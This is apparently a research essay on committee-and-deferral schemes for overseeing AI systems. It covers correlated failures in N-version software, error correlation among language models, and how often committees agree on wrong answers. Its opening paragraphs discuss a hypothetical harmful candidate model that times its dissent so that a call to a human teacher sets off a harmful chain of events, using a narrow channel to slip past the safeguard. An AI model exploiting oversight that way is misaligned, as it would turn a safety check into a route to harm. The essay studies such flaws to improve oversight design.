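A harmful candidate can't force an action on its own, but it can make the system ask a question by disagreeing. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski considered this the method's most serious flaw. A candidate could make a self-driving car ask for help during a difficult manoeuvre, or time a question so that the request itself sets off a harmful chain of events.

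Cohen answered that a candidate can do this only once, because the system will remove it when the teacher's answer shows it was wrong. Choosing one moment among a million conveys only about 20 bits of information, which he thought was too little to direct a catastrophe. Adding questions at random times would make any signal harder to read. In the car example, the system could warn a person a few steps in advance, so that they would already be watching the road when it needed them. Demski still worried that a sufficiently capable model would find a use for even a narrow channel.

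Cohen's argument works best when one answer from the teacher can rule out a candidate. If the teacher's answers vary, a candidate that gets only their probabilities wrong will lose weight gradually, and may trigger several questions to the teacher first. The argument doesn't apply to an ordinary committee whose members stay fixed, because a faulty member can keep triggering calls to the teacher. An operator can limit these calls by logging which member dissents and replacing any that is often alone and wrong.

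### Why five trained networks are different

The proof for this method, like the one for query by committee, requires the truth to be among the kept candidates. Training five networks from different random starts doesn't guarantee that, because it only runs the same search five times and keeps whatever it finds. The imitator also updates the weight it gives each candidate after every answer, whereas a committee usually gives all its members equal weight until someone retrains them.

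Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher in the discussion, argued that ordinary training is closer to finding the single most probable model than to listing the top *N*. He saw strong evidence that models from the same training process behave alike, and expected them to become more alike as networks grew. Kosoy thought that random starts or added noise during training might still produce something like the top *N*, but agreed that there was no formal guarantee of this. Another commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* suggested that a committee of neural networks might share errors. Cohen agreed, and said he claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

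Demski's essay shows that the safety of a committee of models depends heavily on whether their training runs are independent. A committee that acts only when its members are unanimous needs one sound member to block a harmful action. If one training run in ten produced a sound model, and the runs were independent, a committee of 22 would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one. If a shared cause made the runs all succeed or all fail together, the chance would stay at 10 percent however many members the operator trained.

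## Why separately trained models fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced the problem of shared failures in hand-written programs in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs on each input. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, all three fail together on one input in a billion.

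*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that used disagreement much as a deferral scheme does. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a set delay, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. On a Swedish railway, disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Neither system could detect a mistake that both programs made.

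### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

To test whether failures are independent, Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program. Each program read a set of radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

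All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 true-or-false results differed from those from a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, the worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was about 700 failures, or 0.07 percent of the inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that reworks the calculation. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, though the individual failure rates imply fewer than one such input if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

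Programmers working far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one input.

Some of the shared mistakes were gaps in reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only for 0. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

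Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing removes mistakes peculiar to one program more easily than shared ones. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes an experiment with reactor shutdown software that fits the second suggestion. Faults in the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. If training has a similar effect, better students will make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will be common to all the students.

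### The criticisms and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the engineers who proposed N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They objected that the programmers were students, the programs were small, nobody had imposed a development method, and 200 tests were too few. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the critics' own experiments also used students. Knight and Leveson's programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments that reported failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the students had tested their own programs. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made faults that caused failures on some of the same inputs as the faults of a student with no professional experience.

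The critics also said they had obtained different results, but none of the experiments they cited had tested independence statistically. A NASA experiment with 20 programs did, and its team, which included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

Another objection matters more for deferral. The experiment counted a joint failure whenever two programs were wrong on the same input, even if their outputs differed. A critic argued that the system gives a wrong result only if the errors match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority gives no output, so it has also failed. This is a fair reply for an aircraft with no fallback. But when a teacher is available, the system calls the teacher if two wrong answers differ, so the critic's definition is the right one for counting missed errors.

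Bishop raises a different doubt, that the launch problem may exaggerate the effect. Its conditions often combine many checks and are true if any check is true, so an error in one check changes the result only when all the others are false. Suppose the others are all false on a tenth of inputs, and two programs each get one check wrong on 1 percent of inputs, independently. Each program then gives a wrong result on 0.1 percent of inputs. Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 of inputs, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the one in a million that independence would predict from their 0.1 percent failure rates. Bishop estimates that this masking could multiply joint failures in the launch problem by ten to a hundred, which makes the problem something of a worst case.

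Masking can explain only some shared failures. The NASA programs left little room for masking, yet a vote among three of them failed only about four times less often than a single program. The programs failed together mainly because their programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem in nearly identical ways.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The study used 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The published figures for pairs of programs imply that 16 of the 48 failed on exactly the same inputs, although they included programs in all three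 languages.

Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which are almost in a line, the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 5, and the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The points therefore fit inside a circle of radius 6, but every program with this mistake will output that they don't.

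In both experiments, voting still reduced failures, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The last column of the table can be calculated from the failure rates of the individual programs.

| Programmers | Average failures per million, one program | Average failures per million, vote among three | The same vote if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
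| Students (1986) | About 700 | About 40 | About 1 |
| AI coding agents (2026) | 387 | 131 | Less than 1 |

### Inputs that are hard for every member

It may seem odd that programs written independently don't fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why with a short argument about how hard each input is. They imagined the whole population of programs that people might write to a specification, and let θ(*x*) be the proportion that fail on input *x*. For a student, θ(*x*) is the share of training runs, each from a new random start, that would produce a member that gets *x* wrong. The argument has four steps:

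1. A randomly trained member is wrong on *x* with probability θ(*x*). Its error rate *p* is the average of θ(*x*) over all inputs.
2. A second member comes from a separate training run. For a given *x*, one run has no influence on the other, so both members are wrong with probability θ(*x*)².
3. The share of all inputs on which both are wrong is therefore the average of θ(*x*)².
4. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

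P(both wrong) = *p*² + Var(θ).

If separately trained models each failed with average probability *p* and their errors were independent, two of them would both fail on an input with probability *p*². Averaged over pairs of models, the actual probability is *p*² plus the variance in difficulty across inputs, where an input's difficulty is the probability that a randomly chosen model fails on it. This variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so models fail together more often on average than independence predicts. A particular pair may do better or worse than this average.

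For example, suppose θ is 0.01 on 95 percent of inputs and 0.9 on the other 5 percent. A member's error rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 5.45 percent. Two members are both wrong on 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.9², or 4.06 percent of inputs, compared with 0.30 percent if their errors were independent. When one member is wrong, the other is wrong too about three times in four, because the first error makes it likely that the input is one of the hard ones. Five members are all wrong on just under 3 percent of inputs, compared with about one input in two million if their errors were independent.

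Difficulty matters even when it varies less than this. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input causes more than 10 percent of programs to fail, and a single program fails on only 2 inputs in 10,000. If errors were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Because difficulty varies, it takes 17 programs to reach that level of reliability.

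Query by committee assumes that the true rule is drawn at random in the same way as the committee's models, so nearly all of them can be wrong on the same input only by chance. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the true rule is fixed, and the training procedure may produce models that get the same inputs wrong every time, as with most of the warfarin errors that Black and colleagues found.

### Members made by different methods

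Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every member comes from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to members produced by deliberately different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the same argument gives

P(both wrong) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, members made by different methods fail together less often than independent members would. Two members made by the same method, on average, fail together at least as often as independent ones would.

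The table uses the earlier figures, so each method has a θ of 0.9 on 5 percent of inputs and 0.01 on the rest.

| Overlap between the two sets of hard inputs | Both members wrong |
|---|---|
| Complete | 4.06% |
| Half | 2.08% |
| None | 0.10% |
| For comparison, independent errors | 0.30% |

A mixed pair is never worse than the average of a pair from A and a pair from B, because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative and so θ_A × θ_B is at most the average of θ_A² and θ_B². But if B is much less accurate than A, a mixed pair can still be worse than a pair from A.

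Bishop gives an example of negative dependence between faults in reactor protection programs. When the fault in one program caused an error, the output was always 1, and when the fault in the other did, the output was always 0. Since one of those values had to be right, the two faults could never cause an error on the same input.

It is hard to find methods that fail on different inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) distinguishes between letting teams work as they like, in the hope that they will differ, and forcing them to use different tools or methods. The coding-agent experiment forced a change of programming language, but a mistake about circles is as easy to make in Rust as in Pascal. Similarly, a different architecture will help a committee of students only if it makes different inputs hard. Keeping teams apart can also do harm. Littlewood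 and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 partly because isolation would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch errors in the requirements.

### From error correlation to false agreement

The function θ describes a training procedure, but an operator has particular trained models and can measure their errors on labelled inputs. Suppose two of these models answer yes-or-no questions, with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, so the rate of false agreement is the share of inputs on which both are wrong.

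If the errors were independent, this rate would be *p*₁*p*₂. The covariance of the errors is the amount by which the actual rate exceeds that product, and the error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of an event that happens with probability *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

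*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses error rates and the correlation between errors to calculate how often two language models judging whether claims are true will agree on a wrong answer. If each model is wrong on 10 percent of inputs and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent. A correlation of 0.4 adds 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 3.6 percentage points, for a total of 4.6 percent.

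If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, their rate of false agreement can't exceed the smaller of the two or fall below the larger of zero and *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1. With error rates of 10 and 5 percent, it could be anywhere from 0 to 5 percent, and it would be 0.5 percent if the errors were independent. An operator can therefore infer very little from the models' accuracy alone about how often they will be wrong together.

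Gorbett and colleagues also calculate how many of the better member's errors a disagreement exposes. The share is

1 − false agreement / min(*p*₁, *p*₂).

In the example where each member has a 10 percent error rate, disagreement exposes 90 percent of one member's errors if the two members' errors are independent, but 54 percent if their correlation is 0.4. When both members have the same error rate *p*, the formula simplifies to (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ). For accurate members, the share of errors that disagreement misses is therefore only slightly larger than the correlation.

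The correlation is harder to interpret when the error rates differ, because it then can't reach 1. With rates of 10 and 5 percent, the highest possible value is 0.69. At that value, the worse model is wrong on every input that the better one gets wrong, and disagreement exposes none of those errors. The two student programs that failed together on 323 inputs had a correlation of 0.59, the highest possible given their failure rates. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report the correlation as a fraction of its maximum.

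The formula also shows that choosing members for their low correlation can increase the number of missed errors if it means accepting a weaker member. Suppose one member is wrong on 10 percent of inputs, another is wrong on 20 percent, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. False agreement is then 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12, or 5.6 percent. With two members that are each wrong on 10 percent of inputs and have a correlation of 0.4, it is 4.6 percent.

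### Why pairs cannot settle the matter for three

It is tempting to measure the correlation for each pair of members and use the average to judge a larger committee. Suppose three members answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each is wrong on 100 of them, and each pair is wrong together on 10. That is exactly what independence predicts for a pair, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. Yet the number of questions on which all three are wrong could be 0, 1 or 10:

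| Questions out of 1,000 | Joint errors of the pairs never coincide | Fully independent errors | Joint errors of the pairs always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Exactly two wrong | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Exactly one wrong | 240 | 243 | 270 |
| All three right | 730 | 729 | 720 |
| Members disagree | 270 | 270 | 270 |

The members also disagree on 270 questions in every case, so the share of inputs deferred does not distinguish the cases either. When three members split between two possible answers, exactly two of the three pairs disagree. The pairwise figures therefore determine how often the committee splits, but not how often it is unanimously wrong.

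Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, the individual error rates and all the pairwise correlations don't determine how often every model is wrong on the same input. An operator has to count the inputs on which they all fail. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe joint failures, because the chance of a shared error varies from input to input.

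### All wrong, but not in agreement

The all-wrong rate is the share of inputs on which every member is wrong. With more than two possible answers, it can be higher than the rate of false agreement, because members can give different wrong answers, and that disagreement still triggers a call to the teacher.

The gap between the two rates depends on why the members err. In the earlier example, all five members were wrong on 2.95 percent of inputs. Suppose each input has ten equally likely wrong answers and the members choose among them independently. The other four will all match the first once in 10,000 times, so false agreement occurs on about three inputs in a million. If instead a single mistake accounts for 80 percent of the wrong answers on each input, all five will make it with probability 0.8⁵, or about one in three, and false agreement occurs on just under 1 percent of inputs. A shared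 misconception, like the one about circles, is therefore much more likely to cause false agreement than a question that is simply too hard.

The two rates also limit different schemes. Chen shows that a system that always returns one of its members' answers, whether by voting or by picking a member for each input, has an accuracy of at most one minus the all-wrong rate. A deferral scheme can exceed this limit because the teacher is not a member and may be right when every student is wrong. Eckhardt and Lee noted that a system can pass a detected failure to a "higher authority". They still counted detected failures as failures because they were concerned with systems such as flight control and assumed that nothing else could take over in time.

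### What more members can do

Adding members works very well against independent errors, but members trained the same way have nearly the same trouble with the hard inputs. The table continues the example in which θ is 0.9 on 5 percent of inputs and 0.01 on the rest. It assumes yes-or-no answers and a scheme that defers any input on which the members disagree.

| Members | All wrong | All wrong if errors were independent | Inputs deferred |
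|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.45% | 5.45% | – |
| 2 | 4.06% | 0.30% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 2.95% | 0.00005% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 1.74% | Practically zero | 12.3% |
| 20 | 0.61% | Practically zero | 21.7% |
| 38 | 0.09% | Practically zero | 35.1% |

Reducing false agreement below 0.1 percent takes a committee of 38 students, whereas three would be enough if their errors were independent. The larger committee also defers 35 percent of inputs. Most of those are easy inputs that one or two students happened to get wrong, so the operator runs 38 students and still makes many unnecessary calls to the teacher.

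Voting without deferral does even worse on hard inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that if more than half of all possible members would get an input wrong, a larger committee is more likely to have a wrong majority. In this example, a majority vote of five members is wrong on 4.96 percent of inputs, and adding members would raise this slightly, towards 5 percent.

If there are inputs that every possible member gets wrong, adding members cannot reduce the all-wrong rate to zero. Chen describes a simple case in which all members fail on a fixed share of inputs and err independently on the rest. Suppose the fixed share is 2 percent and each member is wrong on 5 percent of the remaining inputs. The all-wrong rate is then 6.9 percent with one member, 2.2 percent with two and 2.01 percent with three, and it can never fall below 2 percent. This floor is not apparent from the pairwise correlation,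 which is only 0.28.

Adding one member trained by a different method can lower the all-wrong rate more than adding several of the same kind. If an operator with five members from the table adds a sixth that is wrong on only half of the hard inputs, with its errors spread evenly among them, the all-wrong rate falls from 2.95 to 1.48 percent. Reaching about the same rate with the original kind would take six or seven more members.

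## How often language models agree on a wrong answer

Each company trains its language models with its own data and engineers, so a committee of models from different companies seems likely to have members that fail on different inputs. Since 2025, several researchers have tested this by comparing many models' answers to the same questions. Most of the models came from separate developers and were not distilled from the same teacher, so they should have less in common than the members of a typical distilled committee.

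### Two models with the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions.

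When both models in a pair answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give a third. On Hugging Face, where most questions had nine wrong options, the average was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

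These percentages cover only the questions that both models miss. If two models miss the same 10 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, they agree on a wrong answer for 6 percent of all questions.

When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate overall. The regression for HELM puts this rate at about 60 percent for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 percent if each is one standard deviation more accurate. Some pairs made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22 percent of the questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.9 percent of them, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

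Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend using a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is what that chance would be for two unrelated models with the same accuracies that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models are each right on 70 percent of four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3, or 52 percent. If they actually agree on 76 percent, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52),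 or 0.5, compared with zero for unrelated models.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both benchmarks, κ rose with accuracy. κ was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture may not add enough variety to offset the trend.

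False agreement can become less common even as κ rises, because better models make fewer errors. Suppose two models answering yes-or-no questions are each wrong on 30 percent of them, with an error correlation of 0.3. Both are wrong on 15.3 percent of the questions. If their error rates fall to 10 percent and the correlation rises to 0.5, both are wrong on only 5.5 percent. But the models disagree on 49 percent of each model's errors in the first case and 45 percent in the second. Deferring when the models disagree would therefore miss fewer errors in total in the second case, but a larger share of the errors each model makes.

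Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 more recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5 percent.

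Models often make similar errors on numerical questions too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the models' errors have equal variance and average zero, the expected variance among their forecasts is only 1 − 0.77, or 23 percent, of the variance of each model's error. Forecasts that are typically off by 20 percentage points would differ from one another with a standard deviation of only about 10 points, so a disagreement threshold for deferring that assumes independent errors would be too high.

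### When every model fails

Pairwise figures can't show how often every model in a larger committee is wrong, so Chen measured this directly for 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 answered 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, and every model was wrong on the same 17, or 5.2 percent.

Chen also used the pairwise results to predict how often all 67 models would fail the same problem. The calculation gives each model a hidden score on each problem, and the model fails if its score is below a cut-off. Chen chose the correlations between scores to match how often each pair of models fails together. The predicted rate was 2.3 percent, or about 8 of the 330 problems. The observed number was higher, which suggests that all the models fail on a few problems for some common reason.

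The evidence for this is limited, because with only 17 such problems, the true all-wrong rate could be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. The prediction also depends on the type of correlation used. An earlier version of the analysis used the correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results instead of their hidden scores, and it predicted only 0.16 percent, which made the excess look thirtyfold. With the corrected method, pairs of models showed no excess, but the excess grew as Chen added models, so it should be smaller for a committee of five than for all 67.

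The all-wrong rate was similar on harder mathematics problems (13 of 298) and on programming problems given to 18 models (5 of 63). But on 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, the 52 models tested never all got the same question wrong.

Chen tested whether the subject or the format was responsible by removing the options from GPQA questions and asking the models to write their own answers, which five language models then graded. All the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7 percent). When the same 79 questions were multiple choice, at least one model had answered each of them correctly.

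The likely reason is lucky guessing. A model that doesn't know the answer still has a one-in-four chance of picking it from four options. If 52 models guess independently, the chance that every one is wrong is 0.75⁵², or about one in three million. Without options, a guess is almost never right, so when no model knows the answer, they all get the question wrong.

Luck has a smaller effect in a committee of five. The chance that all five models guess wrong is 0.75⁵, or 24 percent, but the chance that they all guess the same wrong option is only 0.3 percent, so independent guessing nearly always causes a disagreement.

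Chen's rates are upper limits on false agreement, and the actual rate can be much lower. In an example from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), three models each answered a GPQA question five times. Taking one answer from each model gives 125 combinations. All three answers were wrong in 60 of these combinations, but they matched in only 6 of those 60.

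*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the counts needed to work out both rates for a larger test. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. All nine models were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. They gave the same answer on 319 pairs, so they agreed on a wrong answer on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22.

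According to Kohli, the nine models are worth about two independent votes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of votes is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. This means that the average of the nine votes is as noisy as the average of 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94.

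### Reading activations instead of answers

Two models can give the same answer for different internal reasons, so comparing their activations, the intermediate numbers they compute, might reveal errors that comparing their written answers does not. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged whether claims were true. They compared each model's yes-or-no answer with the prediction of a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims to predict from the model's activations whether a claim is true.

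Pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3 percent of the time when judged by their answers and 9.1 percent of the time when judged by probes. To make these rates comparable, the researchers adjusted the threshold for the answers so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. At the usual threshold, the rate for answers was 30.2 percent, because the models answered yes too often.

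The probes did better because they were more accurate, and their errors were no less correlated than those in the answers. If the members had failed independently, joint errors would have fallen from 9.3 percent of false claims with the answers to 5.4 percent with the probes. Correlation added 4.0 percentage points with the answers and 3.7 with the probes. Disagreement between two probes exposed an average of 43 percent of the more accurate one's errors, or 39 percent with a second type of probe. Probes might therefore give an operator with access to the members' activations more accurate verdicts, but probably not more independent ones. The study turned off step-by-step reasoning in the six models that offered it, so the rates may differ for models that reason before they answer.

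### Mixing model families

Models from the same family, which usually share a developer and much of their training, make more similar errors than models from different families, but the difference is often small. After accounting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, being from the same company made them give the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on HELM. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. On Chen's easier set of questions, the average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On the harder set, it was 0.40 and 0.38.

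Accuracy can affect agreement between models more than family does. Among Kohli's nine models, the three most correlated pairs were each from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini 3.1 Pro's than Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

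Gorbett and colleagues measured how much mixing model families reduces false agreement. Averaged over all pairs, error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 between them, but false agreement only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher between families (8.9 percent) than within them (8.4 percent).

The comparison across all pairs is not quite fair, since two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Leaving them out gives these figures for the first type of probe:

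| Share of false claims that both models accept | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Total false agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Only about half of false agreement came from correlation, so a moderate fall in correlation reduced false agreement by about one percentage point. That reduction disappeared when the researchers compared only models of similar size. The rate of false agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so an operator is likely to gain much more by measuring particular pairs on the intended task than by choosing models from different families.

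### Asking one model many times

Self-consistency is the share of a model's repeated answers to the same question that match its most common answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. The participants asked each question 50 times, taking the questions from GPQA Diamond and the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

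GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time on 77 percent of the GPQA questions, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was this consistent on 62 percent of questions and wrong on 36 percent of those. Although the larger model was more consistent, it was no more accurate overall. Its majority answer was right 48 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for mini. Ding suggests that training after pretraining may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this. In a smaller check on 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was also more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly less accurate.

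In all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark in Ding's data, answers with higher agreement were still more likely to be right. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match in order, and was weakest for GPT-4.1 on GPQA. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step reduced the error rate among its high-agreement answers on GPQA from 39 to 28 percent.

More samples would have left many of the remaining errors undetected. On 28 percent of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who asked it, even though participants wrote their own prompts. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that a stable preference for one wrong answer, the obvious explanation, did not account for all the wrong agreement in the frontier model family it tested.

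Other models usually provide a better check on a model's answer than repeated samples from the same model. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026), agreement with two larger models identified the errors of Qwen2.5-7B better than 100 of its own samples did, though Ali chose this comparison after seeing the data. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between samples from one model and 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy. A vote among three of the different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three samples from the best one.

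Different models can also be consistently wrong in the same way. Ding compared GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 46 GPQA questions. Both models were wrong on 15 of the same questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Ding calculated that the models' general preferences among the answer letters would have produced a match on about 31 percent of the 15, or about 5 questions.

### Letter preferences and faulty questions

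Some shared errors come from the test rather than from gaps in what the models learned. To look for these, Ali gave 24 models from ten families the same 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving the options so that each right answer appeared once under every letter. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81 percent of the time in the original order, so it appeared accurate on questions whose right answer was A.

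Ali then looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what the models' overall skill and the questions' difficulty would explain. The largest pattern followed the answer letter rather than the question's content, and it depended mainly on Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four orders, skill and difficulty left little unexplained. What remained was linked to two pairs of near-duplicate models and, less certainly, to Llama-3.2-1B.

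This weakens the idea that models share particular gaps in their knowledge, but it is consistent with the high rates of joint failure in the other studies. Ali's method allows for some questions being harder for every model, and Eckhardt and Lee had shown that such differences in difficulty are enough to make errors coincide. The method also uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it can't detect models choosing the same wrong option.

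In a smaller test, Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50 to 29 percent, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Its majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35 percent of questions. An operator can use this sensitivity by showing each committee member the options in a different order and comparing the content of their answers. Members that all tend to pick the letter A will then choose different options, and the scheme will defer the input to the teacher.

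Many models can also choose the same wrong option because it is more plausible than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* corrects for this by comparing how often two models match with how often the other models choose the same options. The correction helps determine whether two models are unusually alike. The uncorrected rate is better for estimating how many errors a check for disagreement will miss, because a wrong answer does the same harm whatever made the models choose it.

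Some apparent errors come from faulty questions or answer keys. In the Colombian test, all 15 models missed five questions. One depended on a document the models had not seen, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed point of law. In the other two, the right answer was an option such as "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose a more specific one. Ding also found GPQA questions that seemed ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

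Faulty questions don't explain all of this agreement, however. Kohli deliberately included sentence pairs on which people disagreed, but looked separately at 179 pairs on which at least 80 percent of the annotators gave the same answer. Even on these, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes.

### Deferring to a stronger model

Kohli and Manrique et al. both argue that voting adds little, because the best single model did about as well as the majority or better. This matters less for deferral, because split votes go to the teacher. The next table shows what a deferral scheme would have done, calculated from the published figures. An error in the table is a wrong majority answer.

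| Committee and rule for keeping an input | Inputs deferred | Share of errors deferred | Error rate among kept inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models, if unanimous | 68% | 90% | 9% |
| Fifteen models on Colombian law, if unanimous | 67–69% | At least 90% | At most 5% |
| GPT-4.1 on GPQA, if 80% of samples agree | 23% | 29% | 48% |
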